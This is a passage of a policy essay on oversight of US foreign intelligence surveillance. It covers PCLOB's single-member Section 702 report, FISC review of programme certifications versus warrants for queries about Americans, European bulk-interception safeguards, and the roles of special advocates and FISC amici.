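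*Slaughter* doesn't obviously settle the privacy board's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues private parties. The privacy board does none of these things, so Congress may still have room to protect its members. But LeBlanc and Felten must first show that Congress has protected them, which is difficult because the 2007 statute doesn't expressly limit the removal of board members.

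The case was still pending on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to side with the dismissed members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Four days later, Birle (2026) reported that an appeals panel had considered dismissals from two little-known government boards (*DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

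Even a complete victory would not have kept the board running for long. Franklin had to leave by 29 January 2025 in any case, and Felten could stay only until 29 January 2026. After that, the board would have had only LeBlanc and Williams unless the president nominated and the Senate confirmed a new member. A president can therefore disable the board by leaving seats empty. The board has gone without a quorum before, and it had written guidance for such periods by January 2017.

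### A report approved by one member

On 2 April 2026, 18 days before Section 702 was then due to expire, PCLOB's staff published the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). They concluded that the programme remained one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence, that its privacy protections were robust and that the 2024 reforms were working. They also worried that the FBI might now be running too few searches for Americans' communications, partly because of "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for mistakes.

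PCLOB issued the report under *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), a policy it adopted in October 2024, while the three Democrats were still members and it had a quorum. The policy allows staff to publish a report without a quorum if a full board properly began the project, the remaining members unanimously approve publication, and the report makes clear that no quorum voted for it. The board had approved the Section 702 project in December 2024, and the report's first footnote discloses that no quorum voted on the result.

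So the board appears to have followed its own rules. Williams had argued in her 2025 speech that the policy left the board in a stronger position than in earlier periods without a quorum. She was right in the sense that Congress received a report before the deadline, which LeBlanc and Felten had told the court was highly unlikely.

But the policy gives much weaker protection when only one member remains. Unanimous approval then requires only that member's approval. She also supervises the staff, and no colleague is left to dissent. In 2023 readers could compare the majority's and minority's arguments, but in 2026 they had only one account. PCLOB issued another staff report under the policy, on privacy safeguards in signals intelligence, with a statement endorsing the report "in its entirety".

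The policy also narrows what the board can investigate. Staff can finish projects that a full board began, but they can't publish reports on new ones, make formal requests to the heads of agencies or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The longer the board lacks a quorum, the more likely a new problem is to fall outside any project it may pursue.

Critics rejected the report at once. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a "BethCLOB report". A lawyer for the ACLU objected that the board was supposed to have several members and be independent, but now had only one member and was not independent. The board's spokesperson replied that its professional staff were working under rules that a full board had adopted.

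Senator Ron Wyden made more specific complaints in his statement *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*. He noted that Williams was a former Trump appointee (she had been an assistant attorney general) and accused her of recommending more warrantless spying on Americans. He was alarmed that the FBI had refused to explain why its searches involving journalists and political and religious groups had more than tripled. He also pointed out that the classified annex to the board's 2023 report had addressed the secret interpretation of Section 702 that concerns him, but the new report omitted it.

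Wyden's summary of the recommendation was unfair, because the staff warned only about failing to run searches "where appropriate". The staff's finding that the FBI now follows the rules more closely also doesn't depend on Williams, because the FISC and the Justice Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2025.

The staff's omission of an older interpretation is more troubling. They might have left it out because they had limited their review to changes since 2023, but Congress was deciding whether to renew the whole programme, including whatever that interpretation allows. The government had also promised to use its expanded power over communications companies narrowly, and the unclassified summary offers mainly the government's own assurance that it has done so.

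None of this proves that the agencies have captured the board. Williams disagreed with the Democratic majority in 2023, before the dismissals, so she may already have held the views she expressed in 2026. The immediate threat to the board's independence came from the president, not from the career security officials who worry Glennon. The damage may extend beyond Congress, because courts use the board's reports too. In a 2019 case about Section 702, a federal appeals court took much of its description of the programme from the board's work.

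### Protecting an overseer after *Slaughter*

Congress could start by amending the statute of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to explicitly limit the removal of its members. It could defend the limit by arguing that the board has no power over private parties, though the courts might still strike it down. A weaker rule could require advance notice and written reasons, as the law does for inspectors general. But in January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the required notice.

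The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules to limit a president's control over an independent agency. These rules make sense for a regulator, because it cannot impose new rules without a quorum. But they can be counterproductive for an overseer, because when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) loses its quorum, the surveillance continues and only the review stops.

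A better rule would let any remaining member open an inquiry, demand records and publish findings under her own name. Members of PCLOB can already testify and give advice individually, so this would extend an existing power. Congress could also let members stay until their successors take office, which would remove the advantage of leaving seats empty.

A more ambitious solution is to put the overseer outside the executive branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. A surveillance auditor with the same protection would be much safer from White House pressure. But agencies might resist giving secrets to a body that answers to Congress. The auditor would also need the support of legislators, who Zegart found have little to gain from overseeing intelligence.

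PCLOB now has only one member, and if that member leaves, the board's policy forbids the staff to issue any advice or oversight report.

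## Approving whole programmes or individual searches

Even a fully independent judge can refuse only the surveillance that an agency needs permission for. Some laws require the agency to seek approval for each person it wants to watch, while others let it seek approval once for a whole programme. This difference largely determines which mistakes a judge can catch.

### What the judge sees

Suppose the government wanted an individual FISA order to wiretap the Istanbul broker. The Congressional Research Service explains that the application would have to identify or describe him and state under oath why officials believe that he is an agent of a foreign power and uses the account they want to monitor. The judge would then decide whether there was probable cause. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), in January 2025 the FISC refused an FBI application involving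 a classified technique because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. A judge who saw only the programme's general rules could not have found this gap in the evidence.

When the court reviews a yearly Section 702 certification, it examines the rules themselves. In February 2025 the FISC refused the government's first application to use the programme against the drug trade. Under FISA, information about foreigners only has to relate to a foreign intelligence purpose, but information about Americans has to be necessary to it. The court wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to state the higher standard explicitly. The government amended them and won approval in April. The flaw could have affected any American whose messages were collected under the new certification, and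 a judge considering one broker's account would probably never have come across it.

The two systems also differ in scale. ODNI estimates that in 2025 the government had 606 targets under individual orders and 349,823 under Section 702, about 577 times as many.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a bulk interception warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner sees the case for intercepting a flow of overseas-related communications and the "operational purposes" for which analysts may select messages to read. These purposes must be more specific than "national security", but they don't name people or email addresses. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court would apply in judicial review.

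British law adds a check that Section 702 lacks. An analyst who wants to pick out the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands needs a targeted examination warrant, which also needs approval from a minister and a commissioner. This protection depends on location, so it covers a Turkish student in Leeds but not a British engineer in Istanbul. It applies to the content of messages but not to their metadata.

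| | Individual FISA order | Section 702 certification | British bulk interception warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge considers | Facts about a target and the accounts he uses | Categories of intelligence, rules and past violations | The need for the interception and the purposes for reading messages |
| Usual duration | 90 days for an American | Up to a year | Six months |
| Errors the judge can catch | Weak evidence; the wrong account | Unlawful rules; recurring violations that the agencies report | An unnecessary operation; purposes that are too broad |
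| Errors the judge will probably miss | Facts the agency left out | A badly chosen target or query | A badly chosen search term |

Individual approval offers little protection against a misleading application, as the FISC's four orders against Carter Page showed. But the errors in that case exposed Page and his contacts, while the NSA's false description of its alert list misled the court about a programme that held the call records of millions of people.

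### European courts and end-to-end safeguards

On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases about bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. It accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find threats they don't yet know about, but it required "end-to-end safeguards" because the intrusion on privacy grows as the process moves from intercepting communications to an analyst reading them.

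The court divided the process into four stages: intercepting and initially storing the data, applying search terms, examining the results, and then keeping, using or sharing them. The state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it and be able to review it afterwards.

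The authorising body should at least know the types of search terms the agency will use, though it does not have to be a court or see every term. When a term is linked to an identifiable person, someone inside the agency must approve it beforehand through a separate and objective check. The NSA's internal review of each Section 702 target is roughly this kind of safeguard.

Britain lost over a system that Parliament had already replaced. Under that system, a minister authorised interception without independent approval, applications did not set out the categories of search terms, and terms linked to individuals needed no prior internal approval. Sweden also lost, although a special court approved its interception in advance. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and it did not require officials to consider privacy before sending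 intelligence to foreign partners. People who complained had no effective review. Prior approval could not make up for those gaps because they concerned what happened to the data after the court had given permission.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who wrote a separate opinion in the British case, thought the court had conceded far too much by accepting interception not based on suspicion of particular people. His objection is partly fair, because end-to-end safeguards regulate the collection of innocent people's messages but do not prevent it.

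Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on foreign surveillance a year earlier, on 19 May 2020, in a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and a group of mostly foreign journalists. It held that the constitutional protection of private communications binds German authorities even when they spy on foreigners abroad. The foreign intelligence service could still conduct surveillance without suspecting a particular person, but the law had to limit the purposes and volume of that surveillance and protect journalists' and lawyers' confidential contacts.

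The court also required two kinds of continuous oversight. A court-like body would make binding decisions on the main steps, and an administrative body would check the legality of any part of the process on its own initiative, including by random sampling. The Independent Control Council, which started work in 2022, combines the two.

The American dispute over warrants is much narrower, because it concerns only Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that even if Congress adopted the reformers' proposal, agencies could still search without a warrant for the messages of users outside the United States.

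### The Dutch experiment

The Netherlands, by contrast, recently gave up some prior approval. Under its 2017 intelligence act, a commission called the TIB must approve a minister's permission before the services can hack a computer or intercept cable traffic. A separate committee, the CTIVD, reviewed operations but in most matters could only advise. The services complained that foreign hackers changed servers faster than they could obtain new permissions. In January 2021 an official evaluation led by the former diplomat Renée Jones-Bos found that parts of the law did not fit well with how technical operations work.

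A temporary law took effect on 1 July 2024 and lasts four years. It applies mainly to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The TIB still decides whether an operation may begin, but the services can follow a hacking group to a new server without asking the TIB again. The CTIVD monitors the operation as it proceeds and can order the services to stop and destroy what they have collected. The government can challenge both bodies' decisions before the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court.

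Suppose the services want to add 100 servers to an operation and are wrong about five of them. If prior approval takes three days and catches all five mistakes, the services lose 285 server-days of legitimate access (95 × 3) but never enter the wrong machines. If they can start at once and the committee finds each mistake after ten days, they lose no legitimate access but spend 50 server-days (5 × 10) in machines they should have left alone. Starting at once looks better if access is urgent and the committee is quick, but much worse if the committee takes months. An order to destroy the data also cannot undo what analysts have already learned from it.

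Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 because he objected to how much the bill removed from the commission's prior review. No public evaluation seems to have settled yet whether he was right. A useful evaluation would report what share of the added servers the committee examined and how long its corrections took.

### Is a query a new search?

In September 2011 US agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. The government disclosed only afterwards that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, failed to have the evidence excluded, and pleaded guilty again on the condition that he could appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and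 the Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the rulings that followed.

The argument for requiring a warrant in cases like his has four premises:

1. An American's messages keep their constitutional protection after the government lawfully collects them from a foreigner's account.
2. Searching the collection for that American is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment.
3. Such a search requires a warrant unless an exception applies.
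4. The exception for foreign intelligence does not cover the query in question.

The argument applies even if the original collection was legal. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that the government may collect a foreign target's emails without a warrant, and may continue after learning that one of his correspondents is American. But the court thought a later query of the stored emails should count as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable. It compared the query to searching a mobile phone, for which the police usually need a warrant even if they seized the phone lawfully. It also worried that agents could use a vast store of messages to investigate an American without any reason to suspect him beforehand. The court knew too little about the queries to decide whether they were lawful, so it sent the case back.

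The government answers that it may use what it has lawfully obtained for any legitimate purpose. This argument has some merit, since an analyst studying the Istanbul broker can already read the broker's message to the Ohio dealer without querying the dealer's address. But such a query could also bring up the dealer's messages to every other target in the database, including people with no connection to the broker. That would produce a file on the dealer, whom the government could not lawfully have targeted under Section 702.

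In *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025), Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York accepted all four premises. She recognised a foreign intelligence exception that applies only if the search serves a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and requiring a warrant would be likely to hinder the collection of urgent information. The queries met the first condition but not the second, because agents had run them over many months and the government could not explain how seeking a warrant would have hurt the investigation. She also held that the queries would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

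Hasbajrami still lost. The judge declined to suppress the evidence under the good-faith exception, because the agents had followed court-approved rules and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. She treated the queries that had returned no Section 702 material as harmless.

No other court has gone this far, as a critique in Lawfare stresses. The FISC held in 2024 that agencies could query for Americans without a warrant because their targeting, minimisation and querying procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment. Another federal court decided in an unpublished opinion that a query is not a separate search. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) argues that judges who ruled this way relied heavily on a false assurance from the Justice Department that officials had to review Americans' messages anyway to minimise them. Goitein says that none of the agencies' procedures require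 this, and that the volume, which she estimates at nearly a billion communications a year, would make it impossible. If she is right, those decisions are less persuasive, but the FISC's view of the procedures as a whole could still hold.

The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), and does not appear to have ruled yet. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if the court upholds the warrant requirement, the FISC could continue to permit warrantless queries. In practice, trial judges in New York and the circuit's other states might then exclude the resulting evidence. That would matter to defendants like Hasbajrami, but not to the many people whose messages agents read without ever charging them.

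### Speed and probable cause

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that requiring a warrant "in real time" would be incompatible with protecting Americans. Speed is a real concern, but probably a manageable one. FISA already lets the Attorney General approve individual surveillance in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days, and Congress could write the same exception for queries. There is also a little evidence that agents are rarely too rushed to get permission. The FBI must obtain a lawyer's approval before running a batch of queries, except in an emergency, and ODNI counted no batch queries in 2025 that used the exception. But a judge's approval would take longer than a lawyer's, and urgent queries may tend to be single ones.

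Probable cause is the harder problem. ODNI says agencies often query an American's details as a first step in assessing a possible threat, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. If the FBI finds the Ohio dealer's address in a smuggler's phone, it may have good reason to be curious but nothing close to probable cause. In cases like this, a warrant requirement would often stop agents from reading the person's messages. ODNI objects to this effect, but Goitein considers it the purpose of the rule, because the Fourth Amendment is supposed to prevent officials from reading private mail to find out whether they have grounds for suspicion.

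Opponents also argue that the current rules work. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial on Justice Department audits of 9,089 queries between April 2024 and April 2025. The auditors flagged 127, of which only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. This is good evidence that FBI agents mostly meet the existing standard, at least in the queries they record. But that standard requires that a query be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, so an agent can meet it without any evidence that the American being searched for did anything wrong.

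Some queries are meant to help the person or company named. If foreign hackers have attacked an American company, the FBI may search for the company's details to learn what the hackers took. No judge could find probable cause against the victim, so most versions of a warrant rule would need an exception for consent. That exception would not help when agents must search before they know whom to warn.

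In 2024, a House amendment to require warrants failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). From 2018 to 2024, a more limited rule required the FBI to get a court order before opening the results of queries in a small class of criminal investigations, but Goitein told the Senate that the FBI never complied.

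### How many applications?

The number of applications depends on whether agents need a warrant to run a query or only to read what it finds. The FBI used 7,413 US person query terms in the year to November 2025. According to the official fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), 28 per cent of the queries returned anything from Section 702. If agents needed a warrant only to read results, the sum would be:

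7,413 × 0.28 ≈ 2,076 applications a year

The 28 per cent includes queries that returned only metadata, so a warrant rule limited to content would apply to fewer queries. This design also fits DeArcy Hall's view that queries returning nothing are harmless. But it doesn't fully answer the privacy objection, because an agent who gets a hit learns that an American has been in touch with a foreign intelligence target, or that a target has mentioned him.

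FISC judges have ordinary caseloads elsewhere and take turns on duty, usually for a week. With 2,076 applications a year, the duty judge would get about 40 a week and have an hour for each if she did nothing else. If agents needed a warrant before running any query, there would be 7,413 applications a year, or about 143 a week, and she would have 17 minutes for each. The court would need more judges in either case, but only the first workload looks close to manageable with a modest expansion. The government would also need more lawyers. If each application took ten hours, the first workload would occupy about 12 lawyers full time, and the second would occupy about 42.

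Several features of the count make the true workload uncertain:

- **Exceptions.** Emergencies would still need an application afterwards, but consent would remove some cases entirely. The FBI made an estimated 786 of its queries mainly to protect the person named.
- **Several terms for one person.** An American with three email addresses and a passport number may account for four query terms, and one warrant could cover all of them.
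- **Batches.** If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as US person queries.
- **Repeated searches.** The FBI counts a term once however often agents use it. A search six months later might need a new warrant.
- **Other agencies.** The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center reported another 7,724 terms for searches that could reach content. They may also get more hits, because the FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of targets.

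The count also leaves out queries that nobody recorded. Goitein describes a filter that let FBI agents choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a target and then read their communications. The FBI did not regard this as querying, so it kept no count. In September 2024 the Justice Department told the FISC that it was evaluating how the FBI used the tool. The department later decided that these searches were queries, but told the court that it did not yet have access to historical data on them. The 2025 total may be more complete, but nobody can correct the earlier figures without that data.

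A warrant rule would change the total. Agents might run fewer queries if they had to write an application for each hit, or more if they could check for hits freely. So 2,076 is a reasonable starting estimate for an FBI rule that requires a warrant only to read results, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Where a judge's approval is worth having

The same arithmetic explains why few people propose individual warrants for every foreign target. If the FISC's duty judge had to approve all 349,823 targets once a year, she would have about 21 seconds for each. Her approval would add almost nothing to the NSA's own review, and might make that review worse if analysts relied on her to catch mistakes. For these decisions, it makes more sense for a judge to examine the rules each year and for an independent body that can end collection and delete data to check a sample of targets.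 The reasoning behind the Dutch law on new servers is similar, though it covers far fewer decisions.

Approval of the rules can also become routine, as the FISC's repeated renewals of the bulk phone-records programme suggest. A yearly application deserves close attention mainly where something has changed, as with the new drug certification, or where the agency's record has got worse. Requiring the government to mark every change since the last approval would help judges find those parts.

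A judge's time is better spent deciding whether the FBI may read an American's messages than approving foreign targets one by one. The cases are few enough for a judge to consider each properly, the facts differ from one to the next, and refusal prevents an intrusion that later deletion can't fully undo. Britain requires this kind of approval for people on its own territory. The FBI would miss some early leads, and Congress may reasonably decide that a standard lower than probable cause is enough for the most serious threats. Whatever standard Congress picks, the FBI's software should keep the results closed until an agent enters a valid court order or records an emergency, because for six years agents ignored a rule that relied on them to ask for an order.

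## Security-cleared advocates in closed proceedings

Lawyers with security clearances can provide some of the opposition missing from secret hearings. A special advocate in Britain or Canada argues for one excluded person, whereas an amicus at the FISC advises the judges. In Sweden's foreign intelligence court, standing privacy representatives attend hearings to defend the privacy of people in general.

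The Swedish government appoints these representatives from among judges and practising lawyers for four-year terms. They can read all the papers in a case and comment on them, and the court may sit without one only when waiting would seriously damage the operation. So the judges don't have to decide which cases deserve a second opinion. But the representatives can't appeal, because the court's decisions are final. They also deal with the same agency for years and never meet anyone it has watched, which puts them at risk of capture.

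### How a British case runs

Suppose British officials tell an employer in Leeds that one of its engineers is helping the Istanbul broker. The engineer loses his job and sues the government, which says its defence depends on secret intelligence. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the government can ask the High Court for a closed material procedure, in which the judge considers evidence that the engineer and his own lawyers are not allowed to see.

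The Attorney General appoints a special advocate for him, a barrister with a high security clearance. If he asks for a particular advocate, officials may check whether anything she learned in an earlier secret case would cause a problem. She then meets him and his lawyers to take instructions. She hasn't seen the secret evidence yet either, so they have to guess what it contains.

Once a special advocate receives the closed material, she may no longer discuss the case freely with the person whose interests she represents. He can write to her, but she needs the court's permission to send a substantive reply, and the government can object. Suppose the file contains a report that he met a broker in Istanbul on 3 May. He may have hospital records placing him in Leeds that day, but she can't ask him where he was without permission. A careful advocate will therefore use their first meeting, before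 she sees the file, to collect his diary, his travel records and anything else that might matter later.

She next argues for disclosure. She may say that some documents are harmless, or that the engineer could safely have a summary, known as a gist. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security. If he finds that a document would not cause such damage, and the government still refuses to release it, he can stop the government from relying on the document or make it concede the related point. Finally, the advocate cross-examines witnesses at a closed hearing. The judge may then write two judgments, one of which the engineer never sees.

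### From *Chahal* to *AF (No 3)*

The British system began with *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), a case in the European Court of Human Rights. Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a threat to national security. A panel of advisers considered the secret case against him, but he had no lawyer before it and the Home Secretary could ignore its advice. The court held that this review was inadequate. It pointed to Canada, where security-cleared counsel could question witnesses in the excluded person's absence. Parliament adopted the idea in 1997, when it created a special commission for immigration appeals involving national security.

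British courts later used special advocates to review control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords ruled that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to instruct his special advocate effectively. Under this rule the engineer would probably learn of the alleged meeting in Istanbul and could produce his hospital records. After the ruling, the government could avoid telling AF more only by giving up his control order, which it did.

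But in 2011 the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to a discrimination claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, so the engineer could not be sure of its protection. People who complain about surveillance get even less protection. Tomkins's *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* treats the secret hearings of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal as a separate system from closed material procedure. The European Court accepted in *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010) that the Tribunal could withhold almost everything from a complainant, because even confirming an interception might alert a real target. The Tribunal can appoint its own counsel to test the government's case, but a complainant who doesn't know whether anyone watched him has little to tell that lawyer.

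### The special advocates' complaints

Before 2013, the main way to protect secret documents in an ordinary damages claim was to exclude them from the case. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, explains that ministers wanted a change because, they said, they had to settle weak claims when they could not use their best evidence. Exclusion could also hurt claimants by hiding documents that revealed official wrongdoing.

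Ouseley's terms of reference let him examine how the new procedure worked but not whether it should exist. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced a joint submission to him from 33 special advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the act. The government's own submission was still unpublished when the advocates replied to it that December, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

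The advocates thought the government had no real incentive to resolve cases quickly. The government blamed delays on the advocates' requests for disclosure and for contact with excluded people. Ouseley said he could not settle that dispute, but he agreed that the advocates badly needed more support staff, training and secure facilities, most urgently in Northern Ireland. He also wanted a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments, available equally to special advocates and government lawyers. Without one, an advocate may not know that a judge has already decided the same point in a closed judgment.

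His proposals on contact were modest. An advocate would not need to ask the court if the government agreed to her message, and the rules would formally recognise a confidential channel for privileged communications. He saw no need to amend the act.

The law had required a review as soon as practicable after June 2018. Ministers appointed Ouseley in February 2021, published his report in November 2022 and replied on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. Law Gazette reported that by then 25 special advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel (senior barristers), had told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. In the foreword to its response, the UK government maintained that the procedure properly balanced fair and open justice with national security. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, replied that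 he would return to the role only if the government implemented Ouseley's recommendations, because special advocates had heard plenty of declarations of intent before. Refusing new appointments gives the advocates some leverage but could leave an excluded person with nobody to speak for him.

### Canada's access to the files

The judges in *Chahal* had admired Canada's use of security-cleared counsel, but Canada later deported people under a procedure that had no such counsel. Two ministers could sign a security certificate declaring a non-citizen a danger, and a judge reviewed it partly on evidence that neither the person nor his lawyer could see. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck the procedure down and gave Parliament a year to replace it. The new law let judges appoint special advocates from a list kept by the justice minister. As in Britain, the advocates need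 permission to discuss the case with anyone after seeing the secret evidence.

Canada went further on access. CSIS had destroyed its notes of interviews with Adil Charkaoui, so nobody could check its summaries against them. In its second *Charkaoui* ruling (2008), the Supreme Court held that CSIS must keep such records and give the reviewing judge everything it held on the person, not just the parts that supported its case. The special advocates could then look for what CSIS had left out.

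The results were substantial but mixed. In 2009 the ministers withdrew evidence against Charkaoui to avoid disclosing it, and his certificate collapsed. A judge quashed another man's certificate that December. In Mohamed Harkat's case, CSIS admitted that it had not disclosed the results of an informer's lie-detector test, and the special advocates gained access to the informer's file. The judge still upheld the certificate, and the Supreme Court approved the revised system in 2014. The next year Parliament let ministers ask a judge for permission to withhold some relevant material from the special advocates.

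### The amicus at the FISC

Congress established a panel of amici for the FISC in the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The court and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears its appeals, must designate at least five people as eligible to serve (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Either court may appoint an amicus whenever it sees fit, and must appoint one for a novel or significant question of law unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

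That exception gives the judge a lot of discretion. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) discusses three cases in which the court proceeded without an amicus. One was the 2016–17 review of Section 702, in which Judge Rosemary Collyer learned the scale of the NSA's forbidden searches. In another, about a lapse in the law on bulk collection, the judge thought only one answer was reasonable. He may have been right, but it is hard for a judge who has heard only one side to know that the other has no good argument. The public can at least count such decisions, because U.S. Courts must report each year how many amici the judges appointed and how often they found an appointment inappropriate.

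RISAA largely closed this gap for Section 702. The court must now appoint an amicus in every yearly review unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. According to PCLOB's staff, the court appointed one for every submission from the act's passage through the 2025 review.

But RISAA also limited amici to the issues the court identifies, and required the court, as far as practicable, to choose people with expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection. Goitein argues that the first rule defeats the purpose of an amicus, who is most useful for raising points the judge has missed, and that the second favours former government staff.

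The first criticism is stronger. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that in one review the court gave the amici two questions. One was whether a new ban on FBI searches solely for evidence of crime covered older data, although the FBI's revised procedures already applied the ban to all of that data. In 2025, according to another release from the office, the court asked the amici how the government's interpretations of the law in its separate drugs application would affect the procedures under review. An amicus who noticed a different problem would have had no right to argue it.

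Amici also have little time. The government made its 2025 submission on 17 January, and the court appointed amici four days later. The court had to rule by 18 March (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2025), which left 56 days for the work of both the amici and the judge. The judge can extend the deadline only in extraordinary circumstances.

The table compares the four roles.

| | British special advocate | Canadian special advocate | FISC amicus | Swedish privacy representative |
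|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks for | An excluded party's interests | The person named in a certificate | Nobody; advises the court | The privacy of people in general |
| Who appoints | Attorney General | Judge, from the minister's list | The court | Government |
| Access | Closed material in the case | CSIS's relevant files, with exceptions | Material the court considers relevant | All papers before the court |
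| Contact after seeing secrets | With permission | With permission | None with the target | None with the target |
| Appeal | The excluded party can seek one | If the judge certifies an important question | If the judges refer a question upwards | None |

The yearly American review will end when the current approval expires, unless Congress renews Section 702. The general rule on appointing advocates for novel questions would survive, but the near-automatic appointments would stop because there would be no yearly reviews.

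### Where amici changed the result

The clearest success came in 2018. The government asked the FISC to approve procedures that did not require the FBI to record its searches for Americans separately from its other searches. The amici argued that the procedures broke a law Congress had passed that January, and that agents should write down their reasons before reading an American's messages. Judge James Boasberg, who also had reports of improper FBI searches before him, largely agreed. The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping point in July 2019. It then amended the procedures, and Boasberg approved them that September.

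Arguments that lose can also have some effect. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, one of the first amici, argued that the FBI's searches for evidence of ordinary crimes were unlawful. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed, but he ordered the government to report each time such a search led agents to read an American's Section 702 data.

In 2025 the amici warned that the new drug certification would expose more information about Americans when the NSA searched its data to vet foreign travellers. PCLOB's staff found that the government responded by further limiting how it shared the results of those searches.

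Amici have also lost outright. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* includes a dispute over pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials. An amicus argued that the government could not use them to collect digits typed after a call connects, because those digits might be a bank password. In 2016 the Court of Review sided with the government.

PCLOB's staff write that the court and the government frequently credit amici's arguments, but the staff don't say how often amici win. A win rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the court chooses which cases amici take part in and the government may fix a weak procedure before the court has to rule on it.

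### Arguing without facts

The amici won in 2018 mainly on a question of law, and both sides could read the procedures in dispute. An advocate can also notice that two documents conflict or that a witness has avoided a question, but she is much less likely to discover a fact that isn't in the documents.

The special advocates in the Agent X case correctly suspected that MI5 had told De Simone about X. The government admitted that officials had discussed telling the BBC but insisted that they had not done so. The advocates asked for statements from everyone who had spoken to De Simone, but the government refused, calling further evidence neither necessary nor proportionate. Carr and colleagues concluded that the advocates and IPCO's Commissioner had both thought a disclosure likely, but that after MI5's denials "neither could take the matter any further".

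With more time, the advocates could have asked permission to contact De Simone, who could have answered the question. The restriction protected very little in this case, because if their suspicion was right, he already knew the secret.

In 2025 the same advocates did much better, because they knew a secret version of Sir Jonathan Jones's report existed and could ask for it. The judge also ordered MI5 to hand over underlying documents, and the disclosures that followed revealed IPCO's earlier inquiry. A rule allowing special advocates and inspectors to share closed evidence would have cost very little and might have exposed the false account in August 2022, when IPCO found the authorisation.

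### Wider access, investigators and appeals

Goitein wants Congress to adopt the Lee–Welch amendment, which would bring amici into more cases involving journalists, political candidates or religious groups. Amici would see the material they need, including evidence the government holds that favours the target, and could petition the FISC to send a question to the Court of Review. The Senate passed an earlier version by 77 votes to 19 in 2020, but the bill containing it never became law.

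Goitein overstates her case when she says there is no legitimate argument against these measures. In January 2014 Judge John Bates, who had ruled against the NSA in 2011, wrote to Congress on behalf of the judiciary to oppose a full-time privacy advocate. He argued that most applications did not need one, and that an advocate who could not speak to the target or investigate would do little to test the facts. He also feared that agencies would volunteer less information to the court if an opponent could read it.

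His point about facts is a good argument for giving advocates more access. In the Carter Page case, a lawyer would have needed the FBI's file, not just its applications, to discover Page's earlier contact with another US agency. The fear about candour is harder to dismiss, because the FISC relies heavily on what agencies volunteer. But agencies already have a legal duty to disclose that information, and they have broken that duty even when no advocate was there to oppose them.

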